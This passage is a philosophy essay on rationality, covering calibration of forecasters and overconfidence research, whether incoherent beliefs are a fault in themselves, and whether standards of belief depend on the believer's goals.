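A coherent forecaster can still learn from some of her mistakes. Suppose she assumes that it rains with some fixed but unknown probability, independently each day, and treats all values of that probability as equally likely. After *n* days, *r* of them wet, she gives rain a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it rains on half the days, her forecasts approach 50% and she is calibrated. But suppose wet and dry days alternate. It never rains on the day after a wet day, yet her forecasts for those days also approach 50%. She will never correct this, because she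 gave no credence to such patterns. She could have started with a wider range of possibilities, but she would then have been certain that the truth lay within that range.

*The calibration question* proposes that a forecaster may attribute a bad record to luck, but must weigh this against a sense that her own knowledge is inadequate. The advice is sensible, but Dawid's forecaster can follow it only if she allowed for that inadequacy in advance. Seidenfeld also concludes that long-run calibration can't help us choose between coherent opinions, since two coherent forecasters may disagree every day while each is certain that her own forecasts will be calibrated.

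### Rational people with bad records

Dawid's theorem requires feedback. Without feedback, a coherent person can be certain that she will be badly calibrated. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, imagines an urn containing 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. Before the draw, a person who knows all this should have a credence of 0.6 in heads for each toss, even though she can be certain that the frequency of heads will be either 0% or 100%.

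People can also be miscalibrated because they were unlucky or, like one of Dorst's characters, learned geography from an outdated textbook. Yet psychologists often infer that people are irrationally overconfident when, say, only 60% of the answers they were 80% sure of were right. Dorst argues that we can infer this only if two conditions hold. Suppose Calvin takes a geography test, and we look at the answers he is 80% confident in.

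- **Deference.** If we learned how confident it was rational for Calvin to be in these answers, on average, we should be that confident in each of them. This makes sense if he knows everything we know about the test. It fails if we know that the questions are trickier than they look.
- **Independence.** Once we know how confident it was rational for him to be, learning that some of his answers were wrong should not change our opinion of the others. This fails for the coins in the urn, because if one toss lands heads, they all will.

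When both conditions hold, Calvin's record can be strong evidence about whether he is overconfident. In one of Dorst's examples, Calvin is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and we start out thinking that the rational average confidence is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. We count him as substantially overconfident if it is below 75%, so the probability that he is starts at 37.5%. If 70% of his answers are right, that probability rises to 78%. But if we had also learned something that made his answers 10 percentage points less likely to be right than a rational person would have thought, the same result would lower it to 22%.

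Dorst thinks that a person's score on the whole test often gives us information of this kind. Calvin didn't know his score when he answered, so he could not have taken it into account. If we learn that he got nothing right, we know that none of the answers he was 80% sure of were right, however reasonable he was. Less extreme scores have a similar but weaker effect.

To find out how large the effect is, Dorst simulated Bianca, who can read the exact bias of a coin from its markings. Each of her coins has a chance between 50% and 100% of landing the way she predicts, and her confidence always equals that chance. On tests where 75% of her predictions came true, her average confidence was 75%. On tests where only 60% came true, it was 72.7%, and where 90% came true, it was 77%. When her score is low, she has usually had both harder coins than usual and bad luck, but her confidence reflects only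 the coins. She therefore looks overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, even though her confidence in each prediction is exactly right.

Psychologists find the same pattern in real people and call it the hard-easy effect. Dorst gave 200 Americans 20 random pairs each, drawn from the country's 20 largest cities, and asked which city in each pair had more people. He counted a question as hard if fewer than 75% of the answers to it were correct.

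| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

Dorst compared these results with three models. In the first, people are perfectly rational, like Bianca. The participants' confidence tracked the truth less closely than this model predicts, so if the model suits the test, they were not perfectly rational. Their confidence was still closer to its predictions than to perfect calibration. The second model adds random errors to Bianca's confidence. It fitted well when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, which means people have the right confidence on average but are often far off on individual questions.

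However, this second model hardly ever produced such low scores. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had a score of 51.5% or less, while participants scored 45.2% on the hard questions. Dorst suspects that Independence fails here, because someone with misleading evidence about one American city probably has misleading evidence about others. He therefore tried a third model, in which the evidence is more misleading on some tests than on others. With random errors of only 0.15, it also fitted the data well. But he thought of using it for this study only after seeing the results, and he warns readers to take it "with several grains of salt".

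The third model has settings that Dorst could adjust, so its good fit is rather weak evidence that the participants were rational. The first model has no such settings, and it is enough for his main point. Even Bianca would look overconfident on hard questions, so we can't treat the whole gap between 75.1% and 45.2% as irrationality. We should compare people with her instead of with perfect calibration.

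A critic could object that a low score may itself be a sign of irrationality, since people may choose the wrong city because they reason badly. Dorst replies that people are right more often when they are more confident, so they usually choose the answer that a rational person would choose, even if they are too sure of it. This is plausible on average but less clear for hard questions, where the participants would have done better by tossing a coin. Deference is also doubtful if there is more than one rational way to weigh evidence, since Calvin's standards might then allow more confidence than ours. None of this concerns people who become overconfident because it benefits them.

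### Matching credences to expected reliability

Even if nobody has to be calibrated, perhaps people should match their credences to how reliable they have reason to think they are. Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) discusses a pilot flying to Hawaii who calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel. Ground control then warns her that the altitude may be impairing her reasoning, and that pilots in her situation get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think she should then have a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel, even if her calculation was correct.

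A cocky pilot might reply that she has enough fuel and concluded that she does, so this must be one of the times when a pilot gets it right. To rule this out, calibrationists say she must estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning that led to her conclusion.

Calibrationists disagree about which claim she should have that credence in. Suppose that pilots in her situation are right 60% of the time, and that she mistakenly concludes she has enough fuel when her instruments show that she doesn't. One kind of calibrationist says she should have a credence of 0.6 in her own conclusion, that she has enough fuel, while another says she should have a credence of 0.6 in what the evidence supports, that she doesn't. Schoenfield argues against both views.

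If calibrating to one's own conclusions is enough to be rational, then being rational is too easy. Suppose a woman has an excellent record of reasoning about coins in the morning. One morning she sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and concludes that the next toss will probably be tails. Given her record, she has every reason to think she is reliable, so on this view she is rational to be confident of tails. We can't object that she reasoned badly this time, because under the rule used against the cocky pilot, we can't judge how reliable her reasoning is by how good it is.

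Calibrating to what the evidence supports avoids this, but it also has strange results. Suppose a man concludes from the weather data that tomorrow will be sunny. An infallible oracle then tells him that the data support rain and that his conclusions about the weather are almost always wrong. His expected reliability is close to zero, so on this view he should have a very low credence in rain, because rain is what the data support. He should therefore be confident that it will be sunny, even though he knows that the data support rain and that his conclusions are usually wrong.

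This view is also hard to motivate. If a thermometer is 50% reliable, we should be 50% confident in its reading, and it is natural to treat our own reasoning the same way. In this analogy, though, the reading corresponds to the pilot's conclusion, not to what her evidence really supports. She also can't use the view as a guide, because she would have to know what her instruments show, and she can't trust herself to work that out.

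One could weaken the requirement by making calibration to one's conclusion necessary for rationality but not sufficient. People who have misread their evidence would then have no rational option. Schoenfield points out an odd consequence for the pilot. Turning back could be rational only if she had read her instruments correctly, and in that case she has enough fuel to go on and doesn't need to turn back.

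Schoenfield suggests that calibrationism concerns how to reason, not which beliefs a body of evidence supports. The pilot should move from her conclusion to a credence that matches her expected reliability, because that is the best she can do from the cockpit. Someone on the ground with the same data could still say that the evidence supports something else. This view explains both judgements and gives reasonable advice to a pilot who may have no better way to check her work. But it means that a person can reason correctly by calibrating and still end up with a credence that her evidence does not support.

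### When coherence and calibration conflict

Incoherent credences can be perfectly calibrated if their errors happen to balance out. Van Fraassen describes a forecaster who, on each of 100 days, gives rain a 30% chance, "rain or snow" a 50% chance, and "rain, snow or hail" a 30% chance. She is incoherent, because adding hail to the list can't make it less likely that something on it will fall. If it never rains, snows on 50 days, and hails on ten others, then half of her 50% claims are true, and 60 of her 200 claims at 30% are true, which is exactly 30%.

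Van Fraassen avoids this result by checking each kind of claim separately. But if we divide a finite record into too many kinds, each will contain only a few claims, and nearly everyone will look miscalibrated. We can't tell from the record alone how finely to divide it.

People with coherent credences can also be badly calibrated, even when an incoherent method would guarantee calibration. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an online essay, imagines a program that estimates a physical constant and gives 95% intervals, which should contain the right value 95% of the time but do so only about 1% of the time. An engineer would suspect a bug, whether or not the intervals came from coherent credences. The essay points out that some statistical methods guarantee calibration even for finite samples, under very weak assumptions, and argues that someone who used them would be closer to an ideal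 reasoner than an overconfident Bayesian would.

One such method, conformal inference, works roughly as follows. A clerk weighs parcels on a bad scale and has learned the true weights of the first 19. If the next parcel is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that its error is the largest. Suppose the largest error so far is 3 kg, and the clerk allows 3 kg on either side of the next reading. This method has a 95% chance of capturing the true weight, and it doesn't require her to have any credences about how the scale goes wrong.

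Now suppose the reading is 1 kg, which gives an interval from −2 kg to 4 kg, and the clerk knows that no parcel weighs more than 4 kg. The true weight must be in this interval, so coherence requires her to have a credence of 1 that it is. But if she sets aside every case like this one, the remaining intervals will contain the true weight less than 95% of the time. To keep the guarantee, she has to keep calling all of them 95% intervals and ignore something she knows, much like the doctor who announces 40% for every patient.

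She can avoid the conflict by treating 95% as a fact about the method and not as her credence in this interval. Her employer, who will use the method on thousands of parcels, can rely on the 95%. But if she has to decide whether to put this parcel on a shelf that holds only 4 kg, she should use what she knows about the parcel.

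## Whether incoherence is a fault in itself

The arguments about betting, accuracy and calibration all trace the fault in incoherent attitudes to something else, such as a loss of money or a needless error. But many philosophers think that a Dutch book only reveals a fault that was already there, and some think the fault is simply that the attitudes clash. If so, Ravi is irrational to believe that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate, even if these beliefs never do him any harm.

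### Two ways of being irrational

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Daniel Fogal about Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Suppose Ali also believes that he can't fly. This belief is true, fits his evidence and may well save his life, but it opens him to a new criticism, that his beliefs are inconsistent.

Philosophers explain this by distinguishing structural rationality, which is how well attitudes fit together, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons. For beliefs, the reasons are usually evidence. Ali's belief that he can't fly is his most sensible by the substantive standard, but it makes his beliefs structurally irrational.

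Structural rationality also applies to intentions. Suppose a woman intends to go to medical school and believes she must take the entrance exam to get in, but doesn't intend to take it. We can see that something is wrong without knowing whether she would enjoy being a doctor. To judge whether medical school is a sensible plan, we would need to know her chances, the costs and much else.

Some philosophers think the two kinds of rationality are the same. If a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, then ignoring it is also a failure to make her mental states fit together. But a baseball fan might overestimate her evidence and believe that the Orioles will win today. Because she doesn't realise that her belief goes beyond her evidence, none of her attitudes clash in the way that Ali's do.

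### A reason to use a cleaver

In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall used a similar distinction to criticise the view that all of a person's reasons depend on her desires or ends. One argument for that view goes as follows:

1. It is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends.
2. So a person who doesn't intend the means is failing to respond to her reasons.
3. So people's reasons depend on their ends.

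Suppose Jo plans to murder Jay as violently as possible and thinks that a cleaver would be the most violent weapon, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo is irrational, so by step 2, Jo has a reason to use a cleaver. But Jo had no such reason before planning the murder, and it is hard to believe that planning a murder could create one.

Darwall accepted that Jo is irrational but denied that step 2 follows. In his view, Jo violates a principle of "relative rationality", which concerns how attitudes fit together and implies nothing about what anyone has reason to do. He took the same view of the rule that people should maximise expected utility, given their credences and preferences. An efficient murderer could therefore be relatively rational without having any good reason for the murder.

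Darwall wanted to avoid what philosophers call *bootstrapping*, in which a person gives herself a reason for one bad attitude just by having another. John Broome pointed out that if believing something gave people a reason to believe whatever it implies, every belief would support itself, because every claim implies itself.

On Darwall's approach, Ravi's friend can call him irrational without taking a position on tax. But Ravi can still ask whether he has any reason to be rational in Darwall's relative sense.

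### Narrow and wide scope

Whether coherence requirements lead to bootstrapping depends partly on how we state them. Jo's case allows two versions:

- **Narrow scope:** If Jo has the violent aim and the belief about the cleaver, then rationality requires Jo to intend to use a cleaver.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires Jo not to have the aim and the belief without intending to use a cleaver.

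Under the narrow-scope version, once Jo has the aim and the belief, rationality requires Jo to intend to use a cleaver. If people always have reason to do what rationality requires, Jo has a reason to intend this. The wide-scope version only forbids having the aim and the belief without the intention. Jo can comply by calling off the murder, so it doesn't follow that Jo is required, or has a reason, to intend to use a cleaver. Similarly, a wide-scope requirement of consistency forbids Ravi from holding both of his beliefs about tax, but doesn't specify which to give up.

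Defenders of narrow scope object that the ways of complying are not equally rational. In *Asymmetry, Scope, and Rational Consistency*, Fink (2010) describes someone who sees his neighbours' house on fire and concludes that he ought to help. If he decides to help, he does what his judgement requires. If he instead stops believing he ought to, he is no longer incoherent, but he seems to be cheating. Mark Schroeder calls this rationalization, and argues that deciding to help is the only real way to satisfy the requirement.

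However, we can explain what is wrong with this man without the narrow-scope requirement. He can hear his neighbours screaming, so he has excellent evidence that he ought to help, and he is ignoring it.

Narrow-scope requirements can also conflict with one another. Fink describes Lora, who has severe depression and believes that she ought to take Valium regularly, because nothing else relieves it. Her psychologist has explained that Valium will keep her depressed in the long term. She comes to distrust her own judgement, and resolves not to take Valium if she notices herself thinking that she ought to. She then notices herself thinking this. Under narrow-scope requirements, she must intend to take Valium because she believes that she ought to, but she must also intend not to take it because of her resolution. Under wide-scope requirements, she could avoid the conflict by giving up her belief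 that she ought to take Valium, which is what the evidence supports. Fink concludes that the intuition behind the narrow-scope view is misleading and doesn't justify accepting contradictory requirements.

Wide scope may not prevent all bootstrapping, though. Suppose Jo is psychologically unable to give up either the plan to kill Jay or the belief about the cleaver. Then Jo can become coherent only by intending to use a cleaver. If Jo has a reason to be coherent, and a reason to do something is also a reason to take the necessary means to it, Jo has a reason to intend to use a cleaver after all. Some philosophers reject this principle about means, and Michael Bratman suggests that the reason to be coherent doesn't apply when people can't change the relevant attitudes. One could also deny that Jo has any reason to be coherent.

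### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny takes this last option. Applied to contradictory beliefs, his argument is roughly this:

1. Whether a person should hold a belief depends on her evidence.
2. Her evidence never gives sufficient support to both a claim and its negation.
3. So if she believes both, she already has reason to give up at least one of them.
4. If she gives up every belief that her evidence does not support, the contradiction will disappear.
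5. A separate requirement to be coherent would add nothing useful to this, and she could satisfy it by giving up the wrong belief.
6. So she has no reason to be coherent as such.

Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate but also that income taxes are legitimate, and his evidence supports only the second belief. He should then give up the first. He could also become consistent by deciding that income taxes are illegitimate, but he would then have two unsupported beliefs instead of one.

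Kolodny also appeals to how people deliberate. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Fitting Things Together* explains, facts about coherence seem redundant when we ask what to think. Someone who wonders whether income taxes are legitimate thinks about property and public services, not about which answer would match her other opinions. Noticing the contradiction is still useful to Ravi, because it shows that he has made a mistake about tax. But Kolodny can accept this, since that mistake is what Ravi needs to correct.

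If Kolodny is right, we need an explanation of why incoherence seems so obviously a fault. He suggests that when rationality requires someone to have an attitude, she believes she has conclusive reason to have it, so the requirement seems to her to have authority. Jason Bridges, in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that this explanation fails. We also criticise other people as irrational, and their beliefs about their own reasons don't explain why we think the criticism matters. The explanation also doesn't seem to cover Ravi, who may have beliefs about tax without any beliefs about his reasons for them.

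Others have tried to find a reason for coherence in something else that everyone needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists being an agent, governing oneself and being intelligible to others among the candidates. Defenders of each proposal have to show both that coherence is necessary or helpful for it and that everyone has a reason to want it. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has clearly shown both. Ravi, for example, seems to govern his own life well.

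### Broome and Worsnip

Broome identifies rationality with coherence and treats whether people ought to be rational as a separate question. As Daoust noted, Broome has found no satisfactory argument that they ought to be, but he may not need one. The philosopher H. A. Prichard thought it was a mistake to look for a further reason to do what is morally right, and some philosophers say the same about being coherent. But Ravi could fairly reply that it is much more obvious that he shouldn't be cruel than that he shouldn't have conflicting opinions about tax.

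Broome's stronger reply to Kolodny is that a person's reasons don't always determine which attitude she should give up. Suppose a woman's reasons allow her to go to the supermarket today but don't require it. She intends to go and correctly believes that she must get on her bike to do so, but she doesn't intend to get on her bike. Her reasons also allow her not to get on the bike, so each attitude is fine by itself, yet she is clearly irrational.

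Kolodny later suggested that adopting an aim can change a person's reasons, so that once the woman has decided to go shopping, she has a new reason to take her bike. This may be true, but it looks like a mild form of bootstrapping. He would have to explain why an innocent decision like hers can create reasons when a decision to commit murder can't.

Credences raise a similar problem. Suppose, as subjective Bayesians think, that Ravi could reasonably have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, or the reverse. Then his reasons rule out neither a credence of 0.6 in rain nor a credence of 0.6 in no rain. But he may not have both, so the fault must lie in the combination. One could avoid this conclusion by holding that his evidence supports exactly one credence in rain, or that it supports a vague credence instead of allowing a choice among precise ones.

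Alex Worsnip defends the view that structural and substantive rationality are both genuine and that neither reduces to the other. According to Daoust (2023), he answers Kolodny's point about deliberation by arguing that we should structure our deliberation to treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits. On this view, Ravi may conclude that all taxes are illegitimate, that income taxes are legitimate and so not all taxes are illegitimate, or that he doesn't know. He should choose among these conclusions by thinking about tax. Coherence limits his options but isn't one of the considerations he weighs.

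This explains well how coherence could matter even though people rarely give it as a reason for a belief. Worsnip thinks Ravi has a genuine reason to respect the limit whether or not he cares about coherence. But Ravi asked why he should respect it, and describing its role in deliberation doesn't answer that.

### Incoherence as a sign of failure

Benjamin Kiesewetter agrees with Kolodny that coherence as such is not a requirement. According to *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of his book of the same name, he defends the traditional view that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. One objection is that people can miss a reason without being irrational. If Lois's fish contains salmonella, there is a reason for her not to eat it, but she isn't irrational to eat it if she has no way of knowing. Kiesewetter replies that rationality only requires people to respond to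 reasons that their evidence makes available.

On his account, a set of attitudes is structurally irrational when at least one of them must be substantively irrational, whatever the person's situation. No evidence could sufficiently support both of Ravi's beliefs about tax, so his friend can tell that he has gone wrong somewhere without knowing anything about tax.

This account also seems to give the right result for the historian. Her evidence could support each of the 300 claims in her book and also the claim that at least one of them is false. Her inconsistency therefore doesn't guarantee that any of her beliefs is unreasonable, so it needn't be a fault.

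The supermarket case is harder for Kiesewetter, because each of the woman's attitudes seems reasonable. He answers that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste resources, so she does have a reason to change something. For instance, she might turn down other plans because she intends to go to the supermarket. But she would seem just as irrational if keeping the intention wasted nothing, and it is unclear how this answer would apply to Ravi's credences about rain.

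On Kiesewetter's view, Ravi has a reason to change his beliefs about tax, but the reason is that his evidence doesn't support at least one of them. Whether this reason applies to someone who doesn't care about the truth about tax depends on whether reasons for belief come from the believer's goals.

### How much coherence believers must have

Having beliefs at all may require some coherence. Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret people as having beliefs only if we can find them largely consistent. Suppose a man says that it is pouring and that it is dry outside, then opens an umbrella in the kitchen and leaves it there when he goes out. If everything he said and did were like this, we would have no grounds for saying that he believed one thing rather than another.

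Philosophers call this a constitutive argument, because it treats some coherence as part of having beliefs. If it works, anyone who has beliefs must be coherent to some degree, whether or not coherence is one of their goals. Ravi could be indifferent to consistency only if many of his attitudes already fitted together.

The argument doesn't yet tell us how much coherence is necessary. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, approaches this question by asking how we predict what other people will do. In one story, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the owner runs in to rescue it. Holmes can predict this because he knows that she wants to keep the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it. Cherniak considers three conditions for having beliefs and desires:

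- **No rationality:** People believe whatever they would affirm, and needn't draw any conclusions from it. Holmes could then predict what the owner would say about fires, but not that she would run.
- **Ideal rationality:** People do everything that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. Nobody could manage this with a limited memory and limited time, even if they had the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe. The owner is sometimes forgetful and careless, so Holmes would have to conclude that she had no beliefs at all.
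- **Minimal rationality:** People attempt some of these actions, but not necessarily all of them.

Cherniak argues that we must be using the minimal condition, since neither of the others would allow the predictions we successfully make every day.

Minimal rationality requires some ability to reason. Suppose we say a man believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he will drown if the dam breaks. If he could never draw a useful conclusion from beliefs like these, he wouldn't act on them, and there would be no point in saying that he had them. Trivial inferences, such as "it is raining and it is raining", wouldn't be enough. He must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given his beliefs, because a creature that acted at random would eventually do something that fit any beliefs we attributed to it.

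This falls far short of full consistency. Cherniak requires only some of the useful inferences, and Ravi surely makes enough of them whenever he shops or finds his way home. Johnston also argues that people can have inconsistent beliefs even if having beliefs depends on how others could best interpret them. Davidson himself allowed for cases like that of Carlos, who could hold both beliefs about the driving test by keeping them apart in his mind.

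Worsnip proposes a stricter connection for particular combinations of attitudes. On his view, attitudes are incoherent when anyone who really has them all must be disposed to revise them once fully aware of them together. If Ravi sees the conflict clearly and has no tendency to change his mind, he may not really hold both beliefs. His shrug would then show that he was secretly uneasy or that his friend had misunderstood him. This is plausible for Ravi but less so for a dialetheist, who may calmly and sincerely believe a contradiction.

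If the connection were so strict that nobody could have incoherent attitudes, there would be no genuine requirements of coherence, because a genuine requirement must be possible to violate. Some philosophers do conclude that there are none. Cherniak's condition allows ordinary inconsistency, so it can't show that ordinary inconsistency is a fault. A creature that fell below his minimum wouldn't be irrational, since it would have no beliefs to criticise. Ravi is well above the minimum, so he could accept Cherniak's argument without changing his beliefs about tax.

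## Whether standards of belief depend on the believer's goals

Kolodny and Kiesewetter would tell Ravi to follow his evidence about tax, but he could reply that evidence matters only to people who want the truth. Epistemic instrumentalists would partly agree with him, because they think reasons for belief come from the believer's goals. Intrinsicalists think evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever their goals are, and that nothing deeper explains why.

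### Epistemology as engineering

W. V. Quine called normative epistemology "a branch of engineering". An engineer can work out how strong a bridge must be to carry trains without deciding whether anyone should build it. Similarly, Quine thought, scientists can find out which ways of forming beliefs lead to truth or successful predictions, and telling people how they ought to reason is just telling them what works for that purpose. This view appeals to philosophers who want to explain everything in terms that science can study. A common objection to their project is that scientists can describe how people think but not how they ought to think. If Quine is right, scientists can do both, because "you ought to reason this way" is advice about how to reach a goal, like "you ought to use thicker cables".

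Hilary Kornblith, another instrumentalist, thought that Quine's comparison with engineering didn't explain why truth is the better goal. As McGrath explains in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith objected that we could just as well develop an engineering of false belief, by finding out which methods produce the most errors.

Instrumentalism is also simpler than its rival, because it needs only one kind of reason for both belief and action. Christopher Cowie, whose argument Côté-Bouchard discusses in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, adds that following the evidence is extremely useful, so it would be a striking coincidence if people also had a separate, unexplained reason to follow it. An intrinsicalist could reply that both reasons have to do with truth, since evidence points to the truth and true beliefs are useful. But she would still have to explain why truth matters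 apart from its uses.

### Kelly's objection

Thomas Kelly, who had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, used cases like that one in 2003 to argue against instrumentalism:

1. If instrumentalism is true, a person has reason to believe what her evidence supports only if doing so would serve one of her goals.
2. On some subjects, believing the truth would serve none of her goals, or would even frustrate them.
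3. If she comes across strong evidence on such a subject, she still has reason to believe what it supports.
4. So instrumentalism is false.

Kelly also gives the example of a film he has not yet seen, whose ending he would rather not know. In Côté-Bouchard's version, Max has missed the last episode of his favourite television series and plans to watch the repeat after work. That morning, a colleague shouts to him that one of the characters dies. Max now has excellent evidence about the ending, but his evening will be spoiled if he believes it. Instrumentalism seems to imply that he has a reason not to believe his colleague and no reason to believe him. But Max would clearly be irrational if he concluded that the character probably survives because believing so would let him enjoy the episode more. He can wish he hadn't heard the news, or try to forget it, but his plans for the evening have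 no bearing on whether the character dies.

An instrumentalist could reject the second premise by saying that Max does want to know how the series ends, but wants more strongly not to find out until tonight. *Against Epistemic Teleology*, a course handout on Kelly's argument, points out that this reply doesn't help with the case of Russell's left hand, since Kelly has no competing desire to remain ignorant about it. Even in Max's case, the reply implies that his reasons overall favour doubting his colleague, which is hardly better than saying that Max has no reason to believe the colleague.

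Kelly objects to the suggestion that, because beliefs by their nature aim at truth, everyone who has beliefs has the goal of truth. Hearts aim at pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone who has a heart has that goal. The suggestion also gives someone who has not yet formed an opinion no reason to believe anything.

Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, objects that insisting everybody wants the truth about everything is circular if our only ground for attributing that desire to Kelly is that he seems to have the reason. Sharadin compares Kelly to Shakespeare's Iago, who seems not to care about morality. Someone who thinks that moral reasons come from a concern everyone shares can't deal with Iago by declaring that nobody could be like him.

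### Content and authority

Côté-Bouchard argues that instrumentalists have often conflated two claims. The first, about the content of epistemic standards, is that being epistemically rational just is taking the means to one's epistemic goals, such as believing truths. The second, about the authority of those standards, is that people have reason to meet them because doing so serves their goals. This second claim leaves open what the standards require.

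Suppose Nancy has no interest in the official beverage of Delaware, and a very reliable friend tells her that it is milk. If the content of epistemic standards depends on her goals, she can refuse to believe him without being irrational. If only their authority depends on her goals, her refusal is irrational, but she may have no reason to mind, like a dinner guest who breaks the rules of Victorian etiquette. This second view is easier to accept, and Ravi could use it to admit that he is irrational and still not care.

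Most replies to Kelly can defend only the claim about authority. If believing her friend would help Nancy win a quiz, she has a practical reason to believe him. But if epistemic rationality consists in pursuing epistemic goals, this reason does not make her belief epistemically rational. Showing that following the evidence is a good general policy would be equally irrelevant to whether her belief is epistemically rational.

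The claim about authority also assumes that having a goal gives a person a reason to pursue it. Côté-Bouchard notes that this assumption is very controversial, and Jo's plan to murder Jay shows why. If planning a murder gives Jo no reason to use a cleaver, we need to know why wanting a toaster gives anyone a reason to form true beliefs about toasters. One could restrict the claim to goals that people have good reason to pursue, but those reasons would then need their own explanation.

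### Kornblith's toasters

Kornblith tried to show in 1993 that everyone has reason to seek true beliefs, without assuming that everyone cares about truth. His argument was roughly this:

1. Everyone wants something.
2. To get what they want, people weigh the costs and benefits of their options.
3. This works well only if their beliefs about those costs and benefits are true.
4. So everyone has a practical reason to want ways of forming beliefs that lead to truth, whatever else they want.

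Someone choosing between two toasters has to work out what would happen if she bought each one, decide how much she values those results, and do some arithmetic. An error at any stage could leave her with the wrong toaster, even if the truth about toasters doesn't interest her.

This is less convincing for Russell's left hand. Mark Schroeder has suggested, without quite endorsing the idea, that errors might spread. If Mary is wrong about how many moons Jupiter has, she might make other mistakes as a result, and one of those might eventually make it harder for her to buy new shoes. Sharadin finds this incredible. He imagines waking up with a groundless belief that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's 22nd birthday, which a colleague corrects a few minutes later. During those minutes he wanted only coffee, and to get it he needed true beliefs about filters, money and opening hours.

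Kornblith could say that what matters is the general habit of following the evidence, which is useful in the long run even if a particular belief is not. In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard compare this to saying that a traveller should follow a usually reliable map even when she has good reason to think it will mislead her. If we allow her an exception, we should presumably allow Max one too.

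McGrath develops a related objection about how strong such reasons would be. A driver has good reason to wear a seat belt whenever her car is moving. When she is only moving it from the driveway to a quiet street, this general policy gives her some reason to put the belt on, but slight discomfort could outweigh it. On the motorway from Philadelphia to New York, she has a much stronger reason, which comes from the danger of that drive and not from the value of good habits. Evidence seems to give reasons of this second kind. If a man thinks his cat is outside and his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf, he at once has a very strong reason to change his mind. That reason is about the cat, and it would be odd for him to explain it by the benefits of believing truths in general.

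McGrath concludes that Kornblith has shown why people should care about having true beliefs, but not why a particular piece of evidence gives them a reason to hold a particular belief. Even the claim that people should care about having true beliefs may be too strong, because Stich, who doubts that we should want our beliefs to be true, could recommend true beliefs about toasters and oncoming cars and more comforting ones where errors are harmless. Whether people can be this selective is an empirical question.

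Willoughby also thinks it is a mistake to look for a single benefit that every true belief provides. He compares accuracy to health, which is useful for so many purposes that even people who don't value it for its own sake have reason to eat vegetables. He calls this kind of goal "embedded". A person can have one without knowing it, just as a child playing her first game of chess has reason to castle before she has heard of castling. Nancy may someday need the fact about Delaware to win a million dollars on a quiz show, and she loses nothing by believing her friend. This is a good answer for people who are merely indifferent, but it is less useful for Max, because believing his colleague spoils the episode for him.

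### Explaining why the reason seems universal

Sharadin presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Everyone has reason to believe what their evidence supports.
- This reason comes from people's goals.
- Reasons that come from people's goals never apply to everyone.

Kornblith rejects the third claim. Sharadin thinks instrumentalists should reject the first and explain why it seems true. The first claim does seem true. If a friend tells a chess player to castle to avoid checkmate, the player can reply that he is tired of the game and would be happy to lose. But nobody can justify believing that the moon landings were faked by saying that he isn't interested in the moon.

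Sharadin's explanation starts from the fact that people want the truth about many things, and that true beliefs about many others help them get what they want. Nearly everyone we meet therefore has reason to follow nearly all their evidence, and we overgeneralize by treating that reason as universal. When someone seems to be an exception, it is usually more likely that we have overlooked one of her interests than that she has no reason to follow the evidence. Sharadin also draws on Sinan Dogramaci's idea that we evaluate beliefs in order to coordinate on shared rules, so that people can rely on one another's conclusions. Calling a belief rational normally implies that it would be rational for anyone with the same evidence, so we are reluctant to admit exceptions.

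This explanation works well for Russell's left hand, since it is hard to be sure that a fact will never be useful, but less well for Max. We know exactly what he stands to lose by believing his colleague, and we can easily suppose that he gains nothing, yet these details don't make it seem any more sensible for him to doubt what he heard. Sharadin can say that our habit of evaluating beliefs persists even in the rare cases where it misleads us. An intrinsicalist can explain our judgement about Max more simply, by saying that it is correct. So Sharadin's explanation shows how instrumentalists could accommodate the judgement, but gives nobody else a reason to become an instrumentalist, and Sharadin does not claim that it does.

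### Shared aims and aims people ought to have

Michelle Dyke has proposed that reasons for belief come from the aims of a person's social group. In Müller and Díaz's summary, a group can aim to find things out, and it adopts standards of belief that help it do so. Each member then has reason to follow those standards, even when her own goals give her no reason to. On this view, Nancy should believe her friend because she belongs to a community that needs its members to respond to evidence.

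Hannon and Woodard similarly hold that following common rules makes people's testimony more trustworthy, which benefits everyone, including those who would sometimes prefer to break the rules. This helps with Max because his own plans for the evening no longer decide the matter. But we can still ask why he should serve the community's aims when nobody would suffer if he privately doubted his colleague. Stephen Grimm, who also relies on other people's goals, holds that we are obliged to preserve anything that could be of use to others. The course handout objects that this would oblige us not to crumple up a piece of paper, in case somebody needed it uncrumpled.

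Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeals instead to the aims a person ought to have. He thinks evidence by itself only permits a belief, and that a person has a reason to hold it if she also has a practical reason to find out the truth. A gardener ought to find out whether his lawn chemicals harm the environment, even if he doesn't care, so he has reason to believe what the evidence shows. Failing to believe what the evidence supports is no serious fault when nobody needs to know about the subject.

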